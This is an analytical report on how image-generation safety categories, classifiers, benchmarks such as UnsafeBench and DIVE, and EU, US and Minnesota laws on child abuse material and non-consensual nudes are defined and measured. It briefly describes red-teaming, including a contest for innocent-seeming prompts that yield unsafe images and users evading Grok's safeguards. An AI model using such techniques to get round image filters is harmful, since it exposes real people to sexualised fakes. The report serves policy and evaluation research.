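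The seven research categories include nothing on politics, but the picture of the politician in handcuffs still counts as unsafe because *Keep It CALM* lists "arrest" under illegal activity. That category would also include a genuine news picture of an arrest, and it does not address the real objection to the generated picture, which is that the arrest never happened.

No list clearly covers the vaping teenager, although Chu and colleagues found that some services produced such pictures freely and others never did. The DALL·E policy's health category comes closest, but it covers illness and treatment, and the teenager looks healthy. A developer who tested a service only against these lists could easily miss the problem.

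### Overlaps, mixed purposes and catch-all terms

Hate and harassment overlap in most of the lists. OpenAI originally defined hate as concerning a group's identity and harassment as concerning an individual. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes I2P's harassment category as attacks on "individuals or groups", which removes the distinction. *ART* files racial harassment under harassment, while *Keep It CALM* puts derogatory treatment of protected groups under hate, so a racist caricature of one man could belong to either category.

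Whether this matters depends on whether a test allows several labels per image. *Unsafe Diffusion* does, so the caricature can count as both hate and harassment. In UnsafeBench, annotators chose one predominant category for each unsafe image. The caricature would count towards either hate or harassment, and the separate results for the two would partly reflect that choice. The overall share of unsafe images would be the same whichever category they chose.

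Other boundaries vary between papers. *Keep It CALM* includes blood and injured bodies under both violence and shocking content. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure* groups its keywords into three themes, placing suicide and self-harm with violence, disordered eating with horror, and rape with nudity. It notes that blood suggests violence in a fight but horror elsewhere. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) treats harassment as a kind of sexual content and gives the example of someone finding a fake profile that uses their photos to post explicit material. Two papers can therefore report results for "violence" or "sexual content" on quite different sets of pictures.

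A category may also end up covering only what a classifier can detect. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested prompts about hate crime and counted an image as harmful if a detector found any blood in it. This test would miss a racist attack shown without blood and would count a bloody accident as harmful.

Political content and spam differ because a company may want to avoid such pictures even when they harm nobody. A photograph of a protest, for example, can cause trouble for a company that wants to stay out of politics. The design service's list also includes politics, health and "Religion & Belief" alongside violence and hate. These may be reasonable commercial choices, but researchers who use the same categories to measure safety can get misleading totals.

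*Unsafe Diffusion* applied its own classifier to 700,000 images from Stable Diffusion's training data and labelled 5.29% of them unsafe. Political images made up 3.99% of the sample, so without that category the estimate would fall to about 1.3%. The political theme in the paper's codebook consisted of street protests and pictures of politicians, so most of the "unsafe" training data may have been ordinary news photography.

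Spam fits even less well, because the word describes how someone sends material rather than what a picture shows. An advertisement for an online casino becomes spam when someone posts it a million times. To find test images, Qu and colleagues had to translate the category into subjects, using search terms such as Viagra, poker and pop-up ads. A classifier could learn to recognise those subjects and still be unable to identify spam.

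The category "illegal activity" mixes legal risk with subject matter, although depicting a theft, as crime films do, is not itself theft. Some of the unsafe prompts in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* would produce pictures with no visible crime. One describes a drug lord showing off his exotic animals, and another describes a forest at night lit by a "deliberately set" wildfire. A classifier that receives only the picture would have no way to tell that the man is a drug lord or that the fire was set deliberately.

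"Shocking" is a catch-all category whose definition has changed with each restatement. OpenAI's definition began with bodily fluids and obscene gestures. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* describes the category as graphic violence, terror and anything else likely to provoke extreme negative emotions. *Keep It CALM* adds corpses, decay, deformity and horror imagery. "Deformity" could cover a respectful portrait of a person with a facial difference. None of these definitions specifies who must be shocked, so annotators must rely on their own reactions, much as Facebook's first reviewers did.

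### Competing meanings of NSFW

"NSFW" causes more confusion than "shocking", because papers use it as a name for the whole task. They attach at least four meanings to it:

- **One class of sexual image:** *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* has a class called NSFW for pictures of men and women, separate from its classes for suggestive pictures and sexual acts.
- **Nudity and similar content:** Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, a test of models that judge generated pictures, divide safety into NSFW and "toxicity". Crime, shocking images and disgusting images belong to toxicity.
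- **Nudity, violence and horror:** *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure* counts an image as NSFW if it shows any of the three.
- **All seven research categories:** *Wukong* uses NSFW in this sense, which makes theft and drug use NSFW as well.

Papers can classify the same prompt differently. Chen and colleagues took their toxicity prompts from I2P, so their test does not count a gory scene from that collection as NSFW, whereas *Wukong* does.

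The choice of category list can considerably change the NSFW rate reported for a generator. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure*, three annotators labelled one image for each of I2P's 4,703 prompts. They found nudity in 15.5% of the images, and at least one of nudity, violence or horror in 41.0%.

That paper's general definition of NSFW, as anything that might offend or cause anxiety, is broader still. The wording comes from Gebru and colleagues' questionnaire for documenting datasets, and Schramowski and colleagues had already used it to define inappropriate content. Broad wording is fine in a question that prompts dataset builders to warn their users, but it works badly as a rule for blocking pictures, because almost any picture might make somebody anxious.

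### Matching classifiers to categories

Developers build classifiers for different category lists, so it would be unfair for a benchmark that compares them to count it as an error when a nudity detector passes an image of a swastika. Qu and colleagues therefore first decided which of the 11 categories in UnsafeBench each classifier was supposed to cover. They read each classifier's documentation, examined its training data, and assigned it every category that seemed to fall within its range.

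Some classifiers were easy to match to categories. Stable Diffusion's filter and the nudity detector NudeNet were assigned only the sexual category. NSFW Detector, which mainly detects nudity and sexual images, was assigned both the sexual and harassment categories.

Q16, with its "morally negative" class, was the hardest classifier to match to the DALL·E policy. Its developers trained it on 2,941 pictures about concepts such as harm, inequality, degradation and deception. Qu and colleagues mapped these concepts onto the policy's 11 categories and counted Q16 as covering nine, all except sexual content and spam.

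This mapping assumes that a classifier trained on part of a category should handle all of it. "Harm" may cover violence, but the policy's health category includes vaccination and therapy, which few people would call morally negative. Q16's F1 on real-world health images was only 0.144. Some of that failure surely reflects the difference between the two definitions, and a classifier that was better at judging moral content might do no better on vaccination pictures.

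Qu and colleagues had to make a bigger assumption about the three general-purpose models in the test. They assumed that GPT-4V covered all 11 categories because OpenAI had written both the model's safeguards and the policy. They inferred the same for two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, because their training data included data generated by GPT-4V. But a model does not necessarily follow its maker's rules, and it is even less certain that other models will learn those rules from data it generates.

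Their own results give some reason to doubt that GPT-4V was already applying the 11 definitions. When they asked it to classify images as safe or unsafe, it reached an F1 of 0.61. Adding the category's definition raised this to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. If it had already been applying the definitions, supplying them should have made little difference, although clearer instructions might also have helped in other ways.

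Later comparisons can make the problem worse by not matching the dataset's categories to those each classifier was designed to detect. Piao and colleagues reused UnsafeBench with nine of its categories, leaving out harassment and health, and reported scores for Llama Guard on all nine. It scored 0 on both hate and spam. The hate score deserves investigation, but the spam score may only mean that Llama Guard was not designed to detect spam. Readers cannot tell from a 0 whether the classifier failed or the category did not apply. A blank cell would have made clear that it did not apply.

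### One list for everyone?

With a common list, researchers could run several classifiers on the same images and attribute differences in the results to the classifiers, without first guessing which categories each one covers. The list would also help outsiders who test services. If every service had published its decision on each category in the list, Chu and colleagues could have distinguished the vaping pictures that a service permitted from those it failed to block.

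Services have good reasons to prohibit different content. Schramowski and colleagues observe that a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different things from an image generator, so they offer their safety method in four strengths. A single list of prohibited content would not suit both a medical publisher, which has to allow images of surgical wounds, and a children's drawing app, which should block them.

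Piao and colleagues show how much the choice of policy can change which images count as unsafe. They wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and asked people to label the same 62 pairs of images under each. Each pair contained an unsafe image and a version edited to remove the offending detail. People labeled 0% of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a picture of a kiss. The researchers made these two policies deliberately counterintuitive to test whether models follow instructions, so the policies of real services probably differ less.

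The two arguments are compatible if the common list only describes pictures and each service decides what to block. For example, the list could distinguish "nudity in a medical drawing" from "nudity meant to arouse". The publisher would allow the first and the drawing app would block both, but a tester could still compare how accurately their classifiers recognise each one. The older lists are too coarse for this because they put both pictures in one category. AIR-Bench comes closer, with 314 entries from which each service can choose. Piao and colleagues object that such a list cannot handle risks its compilers did not foresee, so services would still need to write their own rules for new kinds of picture.

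## Categories defined by law

A service can decide whether to allow battle paintings or photographs of surgery. It has much less choice about sexual images of children and intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, because many countries restrict both by law. The legal definitions are more precise than most researchers' category lists, but they depend partly on a person's age, identity and wishes, which a classifier often cannot determine from a picture.

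### Sexual images of children

EU law defines child sexual abuse material in a 2011 directive, which counts anyone under 18 as a child. The definition covers images of a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and images of a child's sexual organs made "for primarily sexual purposes". It also covers people who only appear to be children. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate such material and makes clear that wholly synthetic images are also a concern. Consent is irrelevant in this category, and an image can belong to it even if it shows no real child.

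American federal law is narrower for images of invented children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor. The following year Congress replaced it with a ban that covers a computer-generated image only if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor. A separate clause covers pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in sexual conduct. A cartoon would not meet the "indistinguishable" standard, so prosecutors usually have to prove that it is obscene under a different statute.

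A service that operates in many countries can avoid most of these differences by blocking every sexual image of anyone who looks under 18, drawn or photorealistic. It still has to decide what makes an image sexual. A diagram in a paediatric textbook may show the same body parts as an illegal picture, and the directive distinguishes the two by their purpose.

### The EU ban on non-consensual intimate images

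The same regulation bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that lawmakers had pressed for one since a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

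The ban covers images, video and audio, and an image must meet several conditions to fall under it. It must be realistic, which according to the regulation's twelfth recital (part of its explanatory preamble) means that it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way. The scene can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one. A lifelike nude of a politician riding a dragon would therefore count as realistic, but an image with a cartoonish or physically impossible body would not.

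The image must also show an identifiable person. This excludes the nursing student's anatomical drawing, because its subject is invented. A generated nude that happens to resemble a real person is harder to classify, because the recital does not specify how close the likeness must be or who has to recognise it. For example, a woman's colleagues might recognise her from a tattoo when strangers would not.

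The image must then show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recital lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if none of these parts is visible and there is no sexual activity. It does not define sexually explicit activity or specify how to treat sheer fabric, body paint or a thong that leaves most of the buttocks bare.

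Finally, the person must not have consented. Consent counts only if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover that particular generation or manipulation. A model who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has therefore not agreed to an AI-generated version. The recital allows medical professionals to make such images for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

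Under the rule for edited pictures, any edit that exposes more of an intimate part or changes the nature of a sexual act counts as manipulation. Brightening an existing nude photograph or replacing its background does not. Applying the rule requires comparing the edited picture with the original, so a classifier that receives only the finished picture cannot apply it.

The European Commission has not yet settled the open questions. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for both bans on the day the bans began to apply, and that comments close on 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidance is final. Even the final guidance may not settle much in court, since the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding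 and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### What general image tools must do

Under the ban, a company may not supply a system intended to produce the prohibited images, such as an app built to undress people. The ban covers supplying a general image generator only if the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.

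The recital lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. It sets no maximum false negative rate. Because the standard follows the state of the art, a classifier that is adequate this year may not be next year, even if its error rates stay the same.

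"Reproducible" is just as hard to quantify. At the 0.52% rate of violating images in OpenAI's tests with sexual prompts, a persistent user would succeed about once in 190 attempts. Neither the new article nor the recital settles whether that is reproducible. They also leave open whether a regulator should count attempts by ordinary users or by people trying to defeat the safeguards.

A provider that releases an open model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use it. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), published on a Swedish campaign site, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems. Someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished tool for undressing people can fall under the ban, but it is less clear whether the ban covers distributing the model's weights (its learned parameters). The answer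 may depend on whether adding a small file that adapts the model to nudity counts as a "significant technical modification".

These gaps matter because the penalties are large. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

Users can also break the ban, but only if they set out to make prohibited material, not if they generate a nude by accident. The ban on use probably does not cover private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. It applies to a "deployer", and the definition reproduced in *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online edition of part of the act, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law may still apply to them.

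### The Take It Down Act and the "digital forgery"

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 restricts publishing intimate images rather than supplying the tools that make them. It covers authentic pictures and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic depiction of that individual.

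The words "as a whole" could make the American test narrower than the European one. A reasonable person would not mistake the politician on the dragon for a genuine photograph, even if the body looked real. A plausible nude with a large "AI-generated" label across it might also fall outside the American test. Under the EU's definition, an unrealistic setting makes no difference if the body is lifelike.

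The lists of body parts also differ. The American act includes uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and the post-pubescent female nipple, along with certain images of sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. The EU also lists bare buttocks, which the American act does not.

Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the person did not consent to publication and did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting. The picture must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have either intended harm or caused it. For a minor, the prosecution must instead prove an intent such as humiliating the child or arousing someone sexually. A classifier could help find candidates for removal, but none of these conditions is visible in the image.

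The act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this deadline and a similar one in the UK with the EU, which sets no fixed deadline for platforms. A removal request provides the missing evidence about consent, but only after someone has published the picture.

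### Grok and the line between revealing clothing and nudity

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, often to put them in bikinis. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026. X announced that month that it would stop Grok's account on the network from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

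An image edited to show someone in a bikini can humiliate them without showing any of the body parts listed in the laws. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Its definition included people in swimwear and underwear, so many of the images would probably fall outside both the EU ban and the Take It Down Act.

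The EU's ban is therefore narrower than the conduct that prompted it. Its recital expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and mentions try-on applications as an acceptable use. A service could go further and block any edit that leaves a real person wearing less. This would catch the bikini edits, but it would also stop a shopper from trying on swimwear using a photograph of herself. Blocking only edits of other people would solve this if the service could tell whether the photograph showed the user.

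Minnesota's test also compares two pictures. The state's law, in force from 1 August 2026, prohibits companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not shown in the original photograph, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The table compares the three laws.

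| | EU ban | Take It Down Act | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law restricts | Supplying or using an AI system | Publishing an image | Letting users create an image |
| Realism | Lifelike face, voice or body, in any setting | Indistinguishable from an authentic depiction, viewed as a whole | Realistic image |
| Nudity | Listed parts, including buttocks | Listed parts, without buttocks | An intimate part absent from the original |
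| Bikini edit of a clothed person | Outside, if no listed part shows | Outside, if no listed part shows | Depends on what counts as an intimate part |

xAI, the company that developed Grok, sued Minnesota on 27 July. It argued that the law restricts free speech and is overbroad, because it covers images that, as Coleman (2026), in *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, summarises the complaint, need not be sexual or even suggestive. This is a serious objection to a definition based on anatomy. Such a definition is easier to apply consistently, but it can also include a picture that nobody would find sexual. Adding a requirement of sexual purpose would exclude that picture and bring back the problem of judging purpose.

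Minnesota has defended its nudify ban as a response to what it called a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material generated by products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. xAI says the tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has sued users it accuses of evading them. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department sided with the company.

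The courts have not yet decided whether the definition is too broad. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to challenge it and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, so other states cannot learn from it how to draft a better definition.

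### Consent, identity and age

A classifier can recognise nudity and photorealism with some accuracy, but it cannot detect consent, because the same picture can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the person shown agreed to. The EU's recital requires a provider that designs a system to make intimate images of real people to include reliable means of collecting and demonstrating their consent. A tick box labelled "I have permission" would hardly be reliable, since the person ticking it may be the abuser.

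General services can avoid having to judge consent by refusing to make any nude image of an identifiable person. This also turns away people who want intimate pictures of themselves and artists working with consenting models. For most image services, that loss is probably small compared with the harm of misjudging consent.

That simpler rule still requires the service to know whether the person is real. The most useful evidence often comes from outside the generated image. If a user uploads a photograph and asks for an edit, the service can assume the photograph shows a real person unless there are signs otherwise. A name in the prompt is also a strong clue. Face matching can identify celebrities, but protecting everyone else this way would require a database of private people's faces, which creates its own privacy problem.

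Other web pages can also supply the identity. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves live on a site. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside a member's biography or portrait. A classifier that screened the pictures on those pages might find only an ordinary official portrait.

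A fictional person has only an apparent age, and even human reviewers may disagree about it. A prompt that requests a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is enough to classify the picture as showing a minor, but writing "aged 25" in the prompt does not make a childlike figure look like an adult. A cautious service therefore has to set a low threshold for apparent youth in sexual images and accept that it will block some pictures of adults.

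Hash matching, the usual method for finding known abuse images, does not help much with new ones. Platforms compare uploads with databases of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that investigators have confirmed as illegal. Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known image for editing, but a newly generated image has no entry in the database, so only a classifier or a person can judge it.

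### Testing without illegal images

To measure a false negative rate, a tester needs violating images. Researchers can collect them for most content categories, as Qu and colleagues did for UnsafeBench, but in many countries it is a crime to possess a test set of child sexual abuse material. American federal law gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence does not cover a researcher who needs to keep hundreds of images so that others can check the results.

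Outsiders have found partial ways around this. When David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the LAION-5B training dataset for child sexual abuse material in 2023, he relied on hash matching and on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully verify the images. The search confirmed about 1,000 images. This method can find known material in a dataset, but it does not measure how often a classifier misses new material.

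A tester can also use lawful images to check the two parts of the task separately. Suppose a system flags a picture only if one model detects a child and another detects nudity, and that the first catches 90% of children in ordinary photographs and the second catches 95% of nude adults. If both rates held for abuse images, the system would catch between 85% and 90% of them, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlapped. This range is narrow enough to be useful, but it rests on the weak assumption that the rates would hold. A model that has learned to recognise children partly from school uniforms and playgrounds may do much worse without them, and tests on lawful images would not reveal the problem.

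The European Union's regulation recognises red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and evaluation as legitimate uses of a system when the aim is to assess its compliance with the ban on child abuse material. This exception applies only where a member state's law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was legally entitled to act. A university in one country might therefore be able to run a test that would be risky in another. The exception concerns the use of an AI system and gives no general permission to collect illegal images for a classifier benchmark.

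In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse images. These tests could show whether a service as a whole fails. Testers would also need to see what the image classifier blocked to learn how much it contributed, and to run acceptable images through it to measure its false positive rate.

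The EU recital's allowance for red-teaming covers only the ban on child abuse material, not the ban on non-consensual images of adults. A tester who generates a nude from a stranger's photograph to see whether a service permits it could harm that person and might break the law. Volunteers can supply photographs and consent to the test, but any resulting nude is then consensual and falls outside the ban. Such a test can measure whether a service undresses real people in uploaded photographs, but not whether it distinguishes people who agreed from people who did not.

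## Turning a written category into labelled images

Developers train and test most image safety classifiers on pictures that people have labelled safe or unsafe. These people, called annotators or raters, decide in practice what a written category covers. If they misread a rule on nudity or disagree about it, their mistakes and disagreements end up in the labels and affect any score calculated from those labels.

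### Two ways to ask for a label

A developer could show an annotator the nursing student's anatomical drawing and ask either "Do you find this picture unsafe?" or "Does this picture show genitals without any visible sign of a medical purpose?" In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) call the first approach descriptive, because it records annotators' own beliefs, and the second prescriptive, because annotators apply a single belief set out in the guidelines. The paper deals with hate speech in text, but the distinction applies to any labelling task.

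Disagreement means something different under each approach. If two annotators apply the same rule to the drawing and reach different answers, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule does not settle the case. The developer can then retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule. If the developer asked for personal opinions, both answers can be correct. The disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion or a slip, and the labels alone do not show which. Röttger and colleagues therefore argue that when annotators give their own views, agreement statistics can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the dataset.

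A classifier that enforces a service's policy needs prescriptive labels, while a company that has not settled its policy may learn more from descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that many dataset builders choose neither approach. These builders give annotators loose instructions and merge the answers into one label per item, so the labels neither record the range of annotators' opinions nor apply a rule consistently.

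To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as either hateful or not hateful. The last column of the table gives kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
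| The question whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The question whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. The first two groups disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that annotators with only a definition fell back on their own opinions. This is worrying for image datasets, because the usual category lists define each category in about a line. The experiment covered only text and one set of guidelines, so the gap could be larger or smaller for images.

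Annotators can agree closely on a bad rule, but written guidelines at least let outsiders see which belief the labels reflect and challenge it. Guidelines never cover every case, so annotators still use some personal judgment even when labelling a prescriptive dataset.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators can agree often without sharing an understanding of the rule. In this invented example, they label the same 100 images.

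| | Annotator B: unsafe | Annotator B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Annotator A: safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 images, so their raw agreement is 80%. But each of them calls 30% of the images unsafe. If they had handed out their labels at random in that proportion, both would have said "unsafe" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the images and "safe" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

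kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the images belong to one class. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label generated pictures in which animals or toy characters represent an ethnic or religious group. The annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images, but about 96% of the images were hateful, so random labels in that proportion would agree about 92% of the time. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.5. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelling gender bias in generated images had almost the same raw agreement,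 95.6%, but a higher kappa of 0.776.

A low kappa on such a lopsided set is a reason to doubt the rare class's labels, though it doesn't prove that most of the labels in the set are wrong. In *AnimalFarm*, the annotators disagreed about roughly as many images as were finally labelled "not hateful", so those labels would be weak evidence for a classifier's false positive rate.

The procedure was fairly strict. Annotators received training and a written definition of hate, recorded their reasons, and could label an image hateful only if it contained recognisable hateful cues. A third annotator settled disagreements. The annotators also saw the original scenes with human figures, which would help them recognise a stereotype. A classifier that receives only the new picture may fail on images that the annotators understood partly because they had seen the originals.

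An annotator may score the same image differently at different times. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rescored some images after six months, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54 (the weighting treats near misses as smaller errors). Most differences were a single step on the scale, and the researchers think the annotator had become more sensitive to mistakes in how the pictures represented people. The scores measured representation rather than safety, but the standards of someone who labels violence or nudity for months could shift in the same way.

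### How UnsafeBench got its labels

Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images for UnsafeBench by searching with 158 keywords. After reading the category definitions, two of the researchers independently marked each image safe, unsafe or not applicable. When they disagreed, a third researcher added a label and the majority decided. The team labelled the images themselves because recognising hate symbols takes expertise and they did not want to expose other people to the images.

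Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, which they call moderate. It was slightly higher for images from the web (0.49) than for generated ones (0.46). The design is prescriptive, but the rules were the short definitions in the DALL·E policy, so modest agreement is to be expected from the experiment with Twitter posts. Three co-authors also probably share more assumptions about unsafe images than three strangers would.

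Majority voting removes this disagreement from the final labels. An image that two of three annotators called unsafe gets the same label as one that all three called unsafe. If a classifier labels the first image safe, the benchmark counts a full error, even though a trained researcher chose the same label.

The "not applicable" label removed more than a fifth of the collection:

| Source | Safe | Unsafe | Not applicable | Total |
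|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images (LAION-5B) | 3,228 | 1,832 | 755 (13%) | 5,815 |
| Generated images (Lexica) | 2,870 | 2,216 | 2,031 (29%) | 7,117 |
| All | 6,098 | 4,048 | 2,786 (22%) | 12,932 |

Qu and colleagues used this label mainly for noisy images, such as blurry pictures or ones with unidentifiable text, and left them out of the benchmark. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers. But an image service must show or block every picture, including those that three experts could not classify, so error rates are probably higher in live use than on the benchmark.

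The exclusions also distort the comparison between web images and generated images, since annotators excluded generated images more than twice as often as web ones. Of the generated images that remained, 44% were unsafe. Across all the images the researchers collected from Lexica, the unsafe share could be from 31%, if all the excluded images were safe, to 60%, if all of them were unsafe. Most of the Lexica images came from Stable Diffusion, and newer generators produce less garbled text, so annotators might exclude fewer images from a similar collection today.

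A single "not applicable" label can also cover two problems. An annotator may be unable to read the lettering under a caricature, or may clearly see a nude figure with no caption but not know whether the rule allows it. Only the second problem requires a better rule. With separate labels for "cannot tell what this shows" and "the rule is unclear", the policy's owner could count how often each occurs.

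### What people from different groups find harmful

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) took the descriptive approach on a much larger scale. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image generated from it. The 637 raters belonged to 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters used five-point scales to score how harmful they found a pair and how harmful others would find it. They could also answer "unsure" and say whether the image made no sense to them or they lacked the cultural knowledge to judge it.

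Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a chance-corrected measure, but the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that divide people. The pairs came from a public contest, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), whose participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that produce unsafe images. Five policy raters, trained to label images by a written policy rather than personal opinion, then checked each submission. Rastogi and colleagues counted the participant's vote along with these five and gave priority to the most evenly split pairs.

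This greatly changed the mix of images. In the full collection, all six votes were "unsafe" for 44% of pairs, compared with 5.5% in DIVE. For another 37% of DIVE's pairs, only the participant who submitted the image had called it unsafe. Therefore, neither the agreement of 0.24 nor any percentage from DIVE describes the ordinary output of an image generator.

The study is more informative about differences between raters who judged the same difficult images. The probability that a woman gave a higher personal harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and only 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age bands. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated the harm to other people.

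Patterns were stronger when characteristics were combined. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had an agreement of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else, the largest contrast of any group that combined age and ethnicity. A rater's group partly predicts how that person will judge a picture, but 0.33 is still low, so members of the same group also disagree a great deal.

The type of image also mattered. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that companies typically use. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each probably flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would pass, while White panels would pass 17 that the others would flag. A company that recruited its annotators from one group could get different labels for about one in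 twenty bias images. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so a worldwide service might find larger differences.

### Policy raters and classifiers on the same images

Rastogi and colleagues also compared three existing ways of labelling the 1,000 pairs. A majority of the policy raters called 24% unsafe. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 34%, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 25%. All three methods labelled 51% of the pairs safe, but only 88 pairs, or 9%, unsafe.

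Those 88 pairs are more than chance would produce, because three independent judges with the same flagging rates would all flag only about 2% of pairs. But the judges disagreed on the remaining 40% of the dataset. The result also reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. In the full contest collection, a majority of policy raters had called 53% of the images unsafe.

The policy raters and both classifiers rarely agreed that a bias image was unsafe. They unanimously flagged 17% of the sexually explicit pairs, 8% of the violent pairs and 4% of the bias pairs, and unanimously passed 68% of the bias pairs. Each missed many bias images that the 637 raters considered unsafe, but these misses are errors only if the relevant policy prohibits stereotypes.

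Quaye and colleagues had found an even larger gap in the contest's first round. Participants labelled 821 images as sexually explicit, and a majority of the five professional raters gave that label to 769 images. The corresponding counts for stereotypes or bias were 407 and 3. The researchers suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly influence what they regard as a stereotype.

Another possible explanation is that participants saw up to 12 images for a prompt before they chose one, while the professionals judged a single image. Someone who sees twelve pictures of secretaries, all young women in tight skirts, can notice a pattern that one picture would not show. If this is part of the reason, no amount of training would enable an annotator or a classifier to recognise the pattern from one image at a time.

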